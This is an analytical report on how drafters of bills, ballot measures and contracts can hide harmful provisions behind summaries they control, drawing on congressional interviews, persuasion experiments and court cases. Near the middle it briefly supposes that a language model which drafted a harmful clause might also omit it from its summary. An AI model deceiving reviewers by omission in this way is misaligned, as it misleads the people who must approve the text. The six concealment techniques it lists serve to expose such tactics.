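# How drafters can hide harmful provisions behind their own summaries, and what can be done about it

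## Who writes the summary of a draft law or contract

A summary of a draft law or contract is a short account, in ordinary language, of what the full document would do if it took effect. Legislatures, election offices and businesses produce many of these summaries because bills, ballot measures and contracts are long, and lawyers mostly write them for other lawyers. A member of parliament receives explanatory notes with a bill, a voter sees a sentence or a paragraph on the ballot, and a shop owner signing up for a payment service gets a page of "key terms" before forty pages of conditions. The person who decides which provisions to mention and how to word them is often the person who wrote the document.

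People tend to read the summary of a draft law or contract, but the text is what takes effect, and one party controls both. A drafter may be able to get a harmful provision passed without argument, and without lying, by leaving it out of the summary or giving it half a dull sentence. Most drafters probably have no such aim, and many gaps between summary and text come from haste or late amendments. But a reader who has only the summary cannot see that there is a gap, let alone tell whether it is deliberate.

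### The basic terms

The *drafter* is the person, institution or AI system that writes the text to be approved. In the United Kingdom and Australia, officials often use "the drafter" to mean parliamentary counsel, the specialist lawyers who put government bills into legal language. But counsel work from a department's instructions. In Australia, a department supplies these for every government bill, almost always in writing, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Legislation Handbook*. Since the department decides what the bill should do, it makes sense to treat the department and its counsel as a single drafter.

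The *reviewer* is whoever must approve or reject the text: a legislator, a voter, an official or the other party to a contract. The *source text* is the full bill, measure or contract that takes legal effect.

A *material provision* is one that could change a reasonable reviewer's decision if the reviewer knew of it. The Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), the UK government's manual for officials who prepare bills, describes an imaginary bill under which anyone selling fireworks would need a licence, the minister could attach conditions and inspect sellers, and sellers could appeal to a tribunal against certain decisions. If the bill also let inspectors search a seller's home without a warrant, that clause would be material even if it took up one line in sixty pages. A clause fixing the size of the licence certificate would be immaterial. Many provisions fall between these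 two examples, and reasonable people will disagree about whether they are material.

### Summaries that governments write for their own bills

The standard summary of a UK government bill is its *explanatory notes*. Parliament began publishing them routinely in the 1998–99 session, as the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The Legislative Process* records. Ministers must now supply them with every government bill except finance and consolidation bills, which come with other explanatory material.

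The department sponsoring the bill writes the notes. The Cabinet Office wants the author to be someone who had a substantial part in developing the bill, such as the lead policy official. Departmental lawyers check the notes for accuracy and neutral tone. Parliamentary counsel, who wrote the clauses, do not have to clear the notes as a whole, though they normally expect to comment on a few technical parts. Officials can start on the commentary as soon as the policy is settled, and sometimes they write the note on a clause before they have seen a draft of the clause. A note written that way describes what the department asked for, so the author has to go back and check whether the clause does that or does more.

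One check comes from outside government. Parliament's Public Bill Office will not publish notes that promote the policy or misrepresent the effect or purpose of a provision. Departments must send it a draft at least two days before they introduce the bill. Its published conditions do not explicitly require the notes to mention everything important, and the Cabinet Office's template begins every set of notes with a warning that they are not a comprehensive description of the bill.

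Australia's equivalent is the *explanatory memorandum*. *Explanatory Memorandums for proposed legislation in Australia* (2025) notes that people in parliaments often use "explanatory notes", "explanatory statement" and "explanatory memorandum" interchangeably. The department that instructs counsel also prepares the memorandum. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet suggests that officials consider basing the notes on each clause on their drafting instructions, so the text and its summary can come from the same document. A senior official then clears the memorandum and the minister approves it.

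This arrangement makes some sense, because the department knows what it meant and can find mistakes in a clause by explaining it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Explanatory memorandums, explanatory statements and other supporting documents* (2025) advises agencies to start writing early because the work may expose weak policy or errors in the draft. But an official who discovers an awkward effect this way also decides whether to mention it in the memorandum.

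Australian courts may use a bill's explanatory memorandum only to confirm the ordinary meaning of a provision, or to settle its meaning where the provision is ambiguous or obscure or where its ordinary meaning would be absurd or unreasonable. A clear clause is still law even if the memorandum never mentions it. In the United States, even the titles, headings and statements of purpose inside a bill generally do not override the plain language of its operative provisions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* explains.

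### Who writes what in Congress

In the US Congress, the closest equivalent to explanatory notes is the *committee report*, in which a committee explains a bill it is sending to the full chamber. Judges and scholars long attributed these reports to "staff" without asking which staff. For *Legislative History in the Modern Congress* (2020), the law professor Jesse Cross asked thirty congressional staffers who writes them. The staffers came from both parties and both chambers and had held eighty-four positions between them. Their answers pointed to three groups with quite different jobs.

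Legislative staff on the committees write committee reports, according to twenty-six of the thirty interviewees, and nobody disagreed. Thirteen added that the author is typically the staffer who developed the bill. These staffers specialize narrowly, sometimes in one part of one federal program, and they write mainly for the courts and agencies that will apply the law. Only one interviewee named the public as an intended audience.

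Legislative staff in a member's own office cover a much wider range of subjects (one House staffer counted seven) and must also think about the member's district. Several interviewees said these staffers often learn what a bill contains from summary material that they get from committee staff, who would have worked on the text itself. Cross treats this finding as tentative because few interviewees raised the matter and two thought practice varied too much to generalize.

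Communications staff handle the press, social media and many of the speeches on the chamber floor. They do not draft bills or review their text, and they rely on the member's legislative staff to tell them what a bill does. Fourteen interviewees said that statements for constituents give up precision and detail, and fourteen said they are meant to persuade. One compared legislative staff to engineers and communications staff to car salesmen. Another described several rounds of removing claims from a press release because the bill had nothing to do with the people it supposedly helped.

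A description of a bill may pass from the committee staffer who developed the bill to a member's aide, then to a press officer, then to the public. The committee staffer may be the only one who has worked closely with the text. If that staffer leaves a provision out of the first summary, probably no one later would put it back.

Cross argues that courts should trust committee reports more than speeches, because the staffers who write the reports know the subject and the bill and have a professional motive to be accurate. That seems right for judges, who need a faithful record of the deal Congress struck. But legislators deciding how to vote need a warning about the provisions they would object to, and the staffer who knows the bill best also knows best which provision would cause trouble. Staffers also have every reason to call their own reports accurate. Cross concedes this, and answers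 that the same people were candid about spin elsewhere in Congress.

Fifteen interviewees said that the minority party's committee staff, who have reason to look for faults, review a committee report before publication. They gave conflicting accounts of whether this always happens with partisan reports on divisive bills, where such review is most needed.

### Summaries by nonpartisan staff

Congress also has summaries written by people who did not help draft the bill. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), a nonpartisan office within the Library of Congress, has written them since 1935, according to the Library of Congress' *Spring 2023 Program* (2023). Its analysts work out what a bill does and describe the major points in plain English, as the head of the section that writes the summaries explained in the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Barbara Perkins* (2024).

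When a member of Congress introduced a bill, an analyst wrote an abstract of its most significant provisions in about 250 words or fewer, according to THOMAS, the Library of Congress's former legislative website. Fuller digests followed if a committee reported the bill or a chamber passed it. An abstract that short will leave out nearly everything in a bill of several hundred pages. An independent analyst has no motive to hide a provision but still has to choose which ones to include. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) also has a backlog of summaries, and when it tried using AI for the work, less than 3% of the results met its standards, as FedScoop reported in *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

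Australia's Parliamentary Library publishes *Bills Digests* for legislators. The library's *Preparing and publishing Bills Digests* (2012) encourages authors to analyse a bill themselves before reading the government's explanatory memorandum. It says that relying on the memorandum as a complete description is "unwise" because departments design memoranda to help legislation pass. A second reader then reviews the digest critically, and a director clears it.

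The Australian Parliamentary Library does not write a digest for every bill. It receives a bill only after the government has tabled it, and debate can follow quickly. When deciding whether to skip a digest, the library considers, among other things, whether the memorandum and the minister's speech already give a balanced view. That must be hard to judge when neither mentions a provision.

### Ballot titles and contract summaries

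A *ballot title* is the short description of a measure that voters see on the ballot. American states differ in who writes it. In California the attorney general writes the title and summary of a citizens' initiative. In Florida the initiative's sponsor writes them. A legislature that puts its own proposal to the voters often writes the ballot question too. A ballot title may therefore come from the drafter, from a neutral official, or from an elected politician who is independent of the drafter but dislikes the measure.

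The party offering a contract usually writes its summary. Banks, insurers, landlords and software companies write both their standard terms and the cover page that describes them. Regulators prescribe the form of some of these pages, such as mortgage disclosures, but many commercial contracts have no equivalent of the Public Bill Office. In large negotiated deals, however, each side can pay its own lawyers to read the text and report back.

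### How much the drafter controls

Readers can better judge how much say the drafter had in a summary by finding out who wrote it and what material they worked from than by looking at the name on the cover, which is a poor guide.

The drafter may write the summary and choose both its content and its wording. Or someone else may write it from the drafter's explanations, such as a reporter working from a press release or a congressional aide working from a committee's summary. This writer may be honest, or even hostile to the bill, but cannot mention a provision that the drafter never brought up. This report therefore uses *drafter-written summary* to mean any summary whose content the drafter controls, whoever writes it.

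Finally, the summary may be an *independent summary*, which someone the drafter does not control writes from the source text alone. The drafter can still bury a clause deep in the text or word it obscurely, but cannot choose what the summary leaves out.

| Summary | Usual author | Usual starting point | Drafter's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK explanatory notes, Australian explanatory memoranda | Sponsoring department | Its own policy and drafting instructions | Drafter writes it |
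| US committee report | Committee legislative staff | Their work on the bill | Drafter writes most of it |
| Congressional aide's briefing for a member | Member's legislative staff | Often the committee's summary | Someone else writes it from the drafter's explanations |
| CRS summary, Australian Bills Digest | Nonpartisan staff | The bill | Someone else writes it from the text |
| Ballot title | Varies by state | Varies | Varies |
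| Contract cover summary | Party offering the contract | Its own terms | Drafter writes it |

Real documents don't always fit the table's categories. Committee staff write a committee report, but the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office supplies the report's cost estimate. Whoever writes a Bills Digest starts from the bill but may well read the memorandum later, and can then adopt the government's emphasis.

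A summary produced by a language model has no row of its own because it could belong in any of them, depending on who chose the model, who wrote the instructions and what text went in. In the fireworks example, if the department has a model write the explanatory notes and tells it to concentrate on public safety, the department is still the author of the summary. If a legislator's aide picks a different model but pastes in the department's briefing, the summary cannot mention the search clause, because the briefing leaves it out. If the aide gives that model the whole bill and asks it to list every new power the bill gives officials, the summary is independent of the department.

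A model's summary may look independent, but it is still drafter-written if the drafter chose the model and told it what to do. For example, a government department could put a "summarize this bill" button on its website that sends a model the full text along with instructions the reader can't see. A company could do the same in the software that customers use to sign its contracts.

When a language model wrote all or part of a draft, a reviewer who asks the same model for a summary is asking the drafter. Starting a new conversation with the model may not solve this. The new conversation has no record of the drafting, but whatever tendency led the model to write a harmful clause could also lead it to leave that clause out of the summary.

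## How far reviewers rely on the summary instead of the text

Controlling a summary helps a drafter only if reviewers rely on it. People who worry about hidden provisions tend to assume that reviewers don't read the source text, that the summary changes what they believe or decide, and that they don't check it against the text even when they could. Each of these could be true without the others. For example, a legislator might ignore both the bill and its summary and vote however the party leadership asks, while a voter might be swayed by a ballot title and still look up the full measure.

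The evidence on what people read comes mostly from Congress, while the evidence on how summaries influence them comes mostly from experiments on doctors, patients, shoppers and voters. None of those experiments gave legislators a text with a hidden clause.

### What members of Congress and their staff read

Gluck and Bressman interviewed 137 congressional staffers from both parties and both chambers for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013). The interviews took place over five months in 2011 and 2012, and each staffer answered the same 171 questions. Most worked for committees, and others worked in the Offices of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn policy ideas into statutory language. The survey was mainly about how courts interpret laws, so much of its evidence on reading habits came up in passing.

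"Members don't read text. Most committee staff don't read text," one staffer said. According to this staffer, everyone else works from section-by-section summaries, and even the very best members read only those.

That is one person's opinion. Without being asked, about 10% of the staffers made the milder point that members and staff use *legislative history* (committee reports and other documents that accompany a bill) to learn in plain language what the bill does. The share who would have agreed if asked could be much higher. Some also said that members are more likely to base a vote on the legislative history than on the bill.

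The survey's firmest evidence comes from eight staffers, who said that members of several committees, including the Senate Finance Committee and the House Budget Committee, vote on a "conceptual" document that describes the bill in lay terms. They never vote on the statutory text. Gluck and Bressman confirmed this by email with staffers on those committees. The full chamber later votes on the text, but members often rely on the committee's vote instead of doing their own research. A clause left out of the conceptual document could therefore get through committee without any member having voted on it, and members who relied on the committee's vote would assume someone had checked it.

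Committee staff may not know the wording well either. The survey's respondents repeatedly said that Legislative Counsel write much of the language, often from an outline or a list of bullet points. A committee staffer who has mostly worked from the outline could write an honest report on a bill and still miss what a clause does.

The staffers trusted supporters' summaries far more than opponents'. When Gluck and Bressman asked how reliable various documents were for legislators, 69% called committee reports in support of a bill very reliable, and only 2% called them unreliable. Just 29% called committee reports in opposition very reliable. Only 7% called opponents' floor speeches very reliable, and 47% called them unreliable. This distrust is understandable because opponents exaggerate, but they are also the people most likely to point out a harmful clause.

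As in Cross's interviews, many staffers were judging their own work, because 109 of the 137 wrote legislative history. Gluck and Bressman acknowledge this, but answer that members would be unlikely to let staff spend so much time on documents nobody valued, and that most of the Legislative Counsel lawyers, who generally don't write legislative history, also found it useful. That is a good reason to think Congress relies on these documents, but a weaker reason to think they are complete.

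More than half of the staffers said legislative history plays a different role in *omnibus bills*, which bundle many bills into one. They said these bills have less of it, and that what exists is often confused. So members may get the worst summaries for the bills they are least able to read in full.

### Members who said they did not know what they had voted for

The US budget bill of 2025, which President Trump called the "big, beautiful bill", was a bundle of this kind. It ran to more than 1,100 pages, and the House passed it in May 2025 by one vote. Within two weeks, two Republicans who had voted for it said they had not known about parts of it.

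One was Mike Flood of Nebraska. More than 500 pages into the bill, section 70302 barred federal courts from spending money to enforce contempt citations for disobeying an injunction issued without a security. A security is money that the party seeking the order puts up to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The section also applied to injunctions already issued. When a constituent asked about it in the first question at Flood's town hall, he replied that it was "unknown to me when I voted for that bill", according to 3 News Now's *Congressman Mike Flood tells crowd he didn't read portions*. *After muscling their bill through House, some Republicans have regrets*, a press report reposted by Representative Ted Lieu's office, recounts that he also said he would have voted no had he realized.

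The other was Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had missed a section that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. She too said she would have voted no, the Washington Examiner reported. At a hearing in June, she said she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, according to MeriTalk. The section took up two pages, and she said members do not get the full text until very close to the vote, according to Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn't Read Trump Spending Bill*. The bill passed by one vote, so either member could have defeated it, at least on that day.

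The Senate later removed the AI section by 99 votes to 1, but the count probably overstates how many senators opposed the provision once they had noticed it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) explains that the Democrats and a handful of Republican opponents were enough to defeat it, and many of the 99 may simply have joined the winning side.

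Both members spoke up after the vote, and ignorance is a convenient excuse for a politician whose vote has become unpopular. It is also an embarrassing one, and one of Flood's constituents called it ridiculous to his face. Still, it would be hasty to blame a summary.

Neither member said which summary they had relied on, if any. Their accounts support the claim that members don't read the text, but don't show whether a summary misled them.

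On May 20, two days before the House vote, 21 members of Congress signed a letter to the Speaker objecting to the contempt section, according to Deadline Detroit's *Michigan GOP Congress members voted for big beautiful bill*. Flood's Nebraska colleague Don Bacon told 3 News Now that he had known about the section but voted for the bill anyway because he cared more about taxes, defense and the border. He was happy for the Senate to remove the section. The state's third House member, Adrian Smith, supported it. All three are Republicans who voted for the bill, and only Flood says he would have voted differently had he known about the section. Reviewers usually have to accept or reject a whole bill, so they may approve one despite disliking a provision in it.

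### How slanted summaries affect doctors and patients

Abstracts in medical research are a fairly close analogy to drafter-written summaries, because researchers write the abstracts for their own articles. They sometimes use the abstract to make a treatment sound better than their results show, which medical researchers call *spin*.

In a trial published in 2014, researchers collected abstracts with spin in their conclusions from cancer studies that had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcome. They wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, 150 with spin and 150 without. The clinicians did not know what the trial was testing. All had published trials, worked on trials or reviewed grant applications, so they should have been hard to mislead.

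Readers of the slanted version rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be nearly twice as large or close to zero.

The slant also had effects that its writers would not have wanted. Clinicians who read it rated the study as less rigorous, by 0.59 points. (The published interval, −1.13 to 0.05, includes zero, which does not fit the reported p-value of 0.034, so a minus sign is probably missing.) They were also more interested in reading the full article, by 0.77 points (interval 0.08 to 1.47). The slant made no significant difference to how important they thought the study was or whether they saw a need for another trial.

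The researchers reported only interest in an article, not whether people went on to read it. Still, the result suggests that an enthusiastic summary can send some readers to the source, so a drafter who wants to keep people from opening the bill might do better with a dull summary.

Spin shifted the ratings of patients and their carers more than those of clinicians. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* describes experiments with 900 members of Inspire, a large online community for patients and carers. Each participant read one news story about a treatment, either in its published version, which contained spin, or in a version the researchers had rewritten to remove it. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

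| Type of study in the news story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without randomization | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Late-stage randomized trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These differences are more than twice as large as the difference among clinicians. Patients' lack of medical training may explain this, although the question and the texts were also different.

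A legislator is in some ways more like the clinicians, since both are professionals reading a summary by the document's own author. But the abstracts oversold a result that they did mention, which an attentive reader could notice, whereas a reader can't tell from a summary alone that it omits a clause. These trials are good evidence that a summary's author can shift expert opinion, but only an analogy for how well an omission would work.

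### AI summaries

In the medical trials, readers judged a treatment from a short account alone. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested a summary that sat on the same page as the material it summarized. In April 2025, the researchers showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four that were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle, written by a model instructed to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

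The summary changed people's attitudes even though everything in it was already in the results. Compared with a page with no summary, the benefits-only summary made attitudes 0.38 points more favorable on a six-point scale, and the harms-only summary made them 0.40 points less favorable. Each shift is modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Xu and colleagues also report that the summaries affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Most of this effect came from the harms-only summaries. The benefits-only summaries, the kind a drafter hiding a harmful clause would write, moved intentions by 0.15 points and policy support by 0.06, and neither change was statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds was not significant either, so these results don't show that one-sided praise doesn't work.

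A summary at the top of the page had a stronger effect on attitudes than one in the middle, though not on intentions or policy support. Benefits-only summaries had more influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the topic. Most bills fall outside a given legislator's specialty, and if the same holds for legislators, those are the bills on which they would be most open to influence.

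The twelve results were a few lines each, and participants could have compared them with the summary in a minute or two. People who were swayed by a summary there seem unlikely to do better with a thousand-page bill. But the participants had little reason to check. They earned a dollar, typically finished the study in under five minutes, and had nothing to approve or reject. They also could not click on the results to read more.

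Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, studied what happens when a summary completely replaces the source. They had 70 people read about products such as headsets and radios, either in the original customer reviews or in AI summaries of them. After reading a summary, people chose the product about 84% of the time, compared with about 52% after reading an original review, and were willing to pay 4.5% more for it.

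The published abstract describes this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 60% more likely in relative terms. Neither figure measures the effect of AI summaries in general. Alessa and colleagues explained to their peer reviewers that they had used only cases where the model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, and UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* adds that they picked extreme examples. The study also had no human-written summaries for comparison. The result is therefore about misleading summaries, whoever or whatever writes them, and it shows that readers who see only the summary mostly believe it. It does not show how often models make such errors.

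The participants who read summaries were in the same position as any reviewer who never opens the source text. The analogy to a legislator is loose, because buying a headlamp is a small private decision and nobody was campaigning against it.

### Ballot wording

Voters are closer to legislators than shoppers are, because they approve a legal text that will bind people.

Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann of Utah State University gave 828 people a ballot question on same-sex marriage under one of two titles. About 39% voted yes under "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and just over 50% under "Protect Marriage". According to The Journalist's Resource's *State ballot questions and the power of wording*, few people switched sides, and the title mostly affected whether they voted or abstained. It had little or no effect on people with a college education. That is some reason to expect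 a smaller effect on legislators, although the slant still influenced the highly educated clinicians in the cancer trial.

These titles described the same measure favorably or unfavorably. A 2016 vote in Pennsylvania came closer to testing the effect of leaving information out. The legislature asked voters to raise the retirement age for state judges from 70 to 75, but the question on the November ballot omitted the current age. A voter who did not know it could easily think the measure would impose a new limit on judges, when it would let them stay longer.

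In *Ballot Initiatives*, Yost describes a Franklin & Marshall College Poll from that September, which randomly gave registered voters one of three wordings. With the November wording, which left out the current age, 64% said they would vote yes. With an earlier wording that included the current age, which the state had planned to use in the May primary, 45% said yes. With the pollsters' own plain-language version, 37% did. Yost thinks the missing age is the most likely reason for the gap, though the wordings also differed in other ways.

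This is the most useful of the experiments for judging the effect of a hidden clause. The November wording was accurate but left out one fact, and that omission seems to have turned a minority into a large majority. Hiding a clause is different, though, because the ballot question described the provision and left out only the fact people needed to understand it.

The actual vote was much closer, 51% to 49%. Yost attributes this to weeks of news coverage of the wording and of a lawsuit over it, from which voters learned what the question had left out. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because polls and elections differ for many reasons.

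A 2010 experiment supports this. Researchers gave about 6,100 people across the United States different wordings of two ballot measures, one on same-sex marriage and one on public funding for abortion. They also showed some participants endorsements from well-known interest groups. The wording affected how people voted, but much less among those who had seen the endorsements. Craig Burnett, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview for *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* (Lucas, 2026) that nobody can know for certain whether wording changed the outcome of a real election, because no state can run the same election twice.

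In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins found that voters who could recall who had endorsed or opposed California's Proposition 7 voted much like voters who could recall basic facts about it. They also stress that such cues help only under certain conditions. An endorsement can alert voters to a hidden provision only if the endorser has found it. If a group has read only the drafter's summary, voters who trust the group will be misled too.

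### Whether readers check the text when they can

The same researchers followed the 2010 experiment with a smaller one in 2012, this time putting a link to the measure's full text directly below the ballot summary. The link was in a separate font to make it stand out, but only 6% of participants clicked on it.

Some of that 6% presumably closed the page without reading much, so the share who compared the summary with the text was probably even lower. But survey respondents have no reason to study a measure that will never take effect. Real voters have more at stake, although each knows that a single vote will almost never decide the result.

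Legislators have stronger reasons to check, and staff to do it for them. But they often lack time, if Greene is right about how late the text arrives. They also can't check everything, so they need some idea of where to look, and an ordinary summary that leaves out a clause doesn't point them to it.

Legislators do have plenty of advice from party leaders, lobbyists and opponents, which the ballot experiments suggest should make them less dependent on the summary. But most of this advice is about the bill as a whole. Flood could infer from his party's support that Republicans were meant to vote yes, but he could learn nothing from it about section 70302. The letter from his 21 colleagues was about that section, but either it never reached him or he ignored it.

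## How a true summary can hide a harmful provision

Pennsylvania's ballot question about judges' retirement age contained no false statement, yet it seems to have misled many voters about what they were voting on. *Deception by omission* means creating a false belief by leaving something out. It is safer for a drafter than lying, because an opponent can disprove a false sentence by comparing it with the text.

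### The water-plant bill

In an invented example, a water agency writes a twelve-clause bill to create a new licensing system for water-treatment plants, and it also writes the summary that legislators will read. Most of the bill is routine. Clauses 1 to 6 require every plant to have a licence and set out the application process, the fees and the water tests. Clauses 8 and 9 cover inspections and fines. Clause 10 lets people who live near a plant or drink its water appeal to a tribunal against its licence. Clause 12 gives existing plants a year to apply.

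Clauses 7 and 11 together let the agency prevent appeals against its own decisions. Clause 7 defines an "emergency period" as any period that the agency declares to be one, without requiring a flood, a drought or any other reason. Clause 11 suspends appeals against licenses that the agency grants during an emergency period. The agency could therefore declare an emergency, license a plant the next day that the neighbors have fought for years, and keep their appeal from reaching the tribunal for as long as it chose to extend the emergency.

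In the summary, the agency writes that clause 7 "defines terms" and that clause 11 "makes related changes to appeals". Both statements are true, but a legislator who reads only the summary won't learn that the agency can end appeals against its own decisions.

### Six ways to hide a provision

The simplest way to hide a harmful provision is to leave it out of the summary. In the fireworks bill, the department could describe the licences and the shop inspections and never mention that inspectors can search a seller's home without a warrant. This works best in a short summary, where readers don't expect to find everything. It is riskier in clause-by-clause notes, where a reader may notice a jump from clause 6 to clause 8, so the drafter has to write something about clause 7.

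A summary can hide a harmful provision behind a true but bland label, such as "technical", "clarifying" or "defines terms". Such labels identify the kind of provision but not its effect. Definitions are especially useful to a drafter because they look routine but determine what other clauses cover. Suppose a bill puts a 30% tax on luxury goods, and clause 9 defines luxury goods to include heating oil. The summary "Clause 9 defines luxury goods" would correctly describe the bill's most important clause without revealing that the tax applies to heating oil.

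A drafter can also describe a provision's minor effect and omit its major one. For example, a lease might let the landlord send notices by email and treat a tenant who doesn't answer within seven days as agreeing to whatever the notice proposes, including a higher rent. The landlord's cover page reads "we can now contact you by email". That is true, but it may mislead tenants more than no summary would, because they will probably assume they know what the term does.

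Sometimes a drafter's summary names a benefit of a provision instead of the change it makes. Georgia's legislature did this in the title of its Yazoo land sale of 1795. If a clause stops hospitals from publishing surgeons' death rates, a health department could say that it "protects patient privacy". The clause might protect privacy a little in small hospitals where readers could guess who had died. Claims like this are hard to prove false because they are partly predictions, and the people making them may believe them.

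A harmful effect is harder to spot when drafters split it across clauses that look harmless separately, as the water agency did. The emergency period in clause 7 has no consequences until another clause supplies them. Clause 11 looks reasonable alone because most people would accept some delay to appeals during a real emergency. The harm comes from combining the two, so the agency could describe each clause quite fully without mentioning it.

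The drafter can also mention the provision but bury it under detail about trivial ones. The water agency might write three paragraphs on the testing schedule and a page on fees, then mention the suspension of appeals in half a sentence near the end. A patient reader can still find it, so this is the weakest of these techniques. But it gives the drafter the best excuse, because the summary did disclose the provision.

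### Utah's Amendment D

In 2018, Utah voters passed Proposition 4, a citizens' initiative that banned partisan gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favor a party) and created an independent commission to propose maps. The legislature then replaced it with a law that dropped the ban and let lawmakers reject the commission's maps without explanation. The League of Women Voters of Utah and others sued. In July 2024, the Utah Supreme Court ruled that the state constitution protects initiatives that reform the government. Lawmakers could still amend such an initiative to help it work, but could weaken it only if the change was narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

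Six weeks later, the legislature called an emergency session and proposed Amendment D, which would have removed this protection if voters approved it in November. Nonpartisan staff attorneys used to write the ballot titles for constitutional amendments, but earlier that year the legislature had given the job to the Senate President and the Speaker of the House, as Justice Diana Hagen (2024) recounts in *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature*. The legislature had also made them responsible for the analysis in the voter information pamphlet and dropped the requirement that it be impartial.

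In a title of about 65 words, the two leaders asked whether to change the constitution to "strengthen the initiative process" in two ways, and listed two changes to ordinary law that would follow.

| Ballot title | What the amendment or the accompanying law would have done |
|---|---|
| "Prohibiting foreign influence on ballot initiatives and referendums" | Banned foreign people, entities and governments from influencing, supporting or opposing either kind of vote |
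| "Clarifying the voters and legislative bodies' ability to amend laws" | Provided that an initiative "does not limit or preclude the exercise of Legislative power", including the power to repeal it; changed nothing about voters' ability to amend laws |
| "Allow Utah citizens 50% more time to gather signatures for a statewide referendum" | Extended the referendum deadlines |
| "Establish requirements for the legislature to follow the intent of a ballot initiative" | Required lawmakers who amended an initiative in the next general session to keep its general purpose intact, "in the Legislature's determination" |
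| (no mention) | Specified that people can reform their government only through the processes in the constitution |

The omission in the last row was harmless. That part of the amendment only wrote existing law into the constitution, and nobody challenged the title for leaving it out.

A district judge declared the amendment void on September 12. The Supreme Court upheld the decision on September 25 and published its reasons a month later. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Amendment D ballot language would have misled voters, Utah Supreme Court says* (2024), the ruling was unanimous and all five justices were Republican appointees. That makes the ruling hard to dismiss as a partisan attack on a Republican legislature.

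The court asked whether the title would mislead a reasonable voter about what they were voting for or against. Hagen found that it would, mainly because voters could not tell from it that they were giving the legislature power to override their own reforms. The word "clarifying" made this worse by suggesting that the constitution had no existing limits for voters to give up. The claim about voters' ability to amend laws was false. The word "strengthen" was close to the opposite of the truth, since the amendment would have let lawmakers repeal any initiative.

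The promise to "establish" requirements was more subtle. The constitution already required lawmakers to respect initiatives that reformed the government. Amendment D would have replaced that protection with a statute that lasted one general session and that lawmakers could repeal at any time or set aside if they decided an initiative harmed the budget.

The legislature answered that the title was accurate, arguing that the ban on foreign influence would strengthen the initiative process and that letting lawmakers refine initiatives was good policy. It also pointed out that the title referred to strengthening the initiative *process*, not the initiative *right*, and that the new statute would cover initiatives that the July ruling did not protect. Hagen accepted that the statute was broader in this respect, and that a ban on foreign influence could reasonably count as strengthening the process.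 But the title applied "strengthen" to both constitutional changes, and the initiative process is over once an initiative becomes law, so repealing the law afterwards can't strengthen the process.

The court considered what the whole title would lead a voter to believe, rather than whether each phrase had some plausible true meaning. This seems the right test for deception by omission. A phrase-by-phrase check would have caught the false claim about voters' ability to amend laws, but the leaders could have deleted those few words and left voters just as misled. The legislature's own resolution described the same provision as one to "provide the circumstances for amendment, enactment, or repeal of law" that voters had passed. That description is entirely true, but it does not indicate that the circumstances are whatever the legislature chooses.

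The legislature also argued that voters could learn what the amendment did from news coverage, the pamphlet and the full text online, and that voiding it "demeans the State and its voters". The Pennsylvania vote gives this argument some support, since press coverage there may have corrected much of the confusion. Hagen replied that a vague title might send a reasonable voter to other sources, but that voters are entitled to trust the ballot without having to verify it.

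Even with an honest title, Amendment D would have been invalid that year. The constitution requires the legislature to have proposed amendments published in newspapers for two months before the election, and the legislature had not done so.

The ruling came too late to remove the question from the printed ballots, so officials did not count the votes on it. States Newsroom's *Amendment D ballot language was misleading to voters, Utah Supreme Court affirms* (2024) reports that Senate President Stuart Adams, who co-wrote the ballot title, complained that the court "took an important decision out of the hands of voters". But the court had left lawmakers free to propose the amendment again in 2026 if they followed the rules.

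They did not bring it back that year, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Battle lines drawn on constitutional amendment to make some ballot initiatives harder* (2026). They proposed two other amendments instead. One would require initiatives that raise taxes to win 60% of the vote. It was losing 62% to 38% in early returns, as Gehrke (2026) reported in *Controversial Utah constitutional amendment losing big across the state*. The other would abolish the newspaper requirement, and it was comfortably ahead.

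### The "technical" copyright amendment of 1999

American copyright law lets authors who have signed away their rights take them back after 35 years. This gives an unknown musician who accepts a bad contract a second chance if the songs stay popular. The right does not apply to a *work made for hire*, because the law treats the employer, or whoever commissioned the work, as its author. A commissioned work counts as made for hire only if the parties agree to this in writing and the work falls into a category listed in the Copyright Act. Until 1999 the list had nine categories, which did not include sound recordings.

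In November 1999, Congress added four words, "as a sound recording", to the list of commissioned works that can count as works made for hire. The change appeared under the title "Technical Amendments" in a satellite television act that was itself part of a huge spending law, as Jeweler (2001) explains in *The “Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000”*. Congress had held no hearings on it. Artists could have begun reclaiming their recordings in 2013, but after the change they might never be able to. Sheryl Crow, Steve Earle, Dwight Yoakam and dozens of others raised the matter with politicians, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Work for Hire* (2000).

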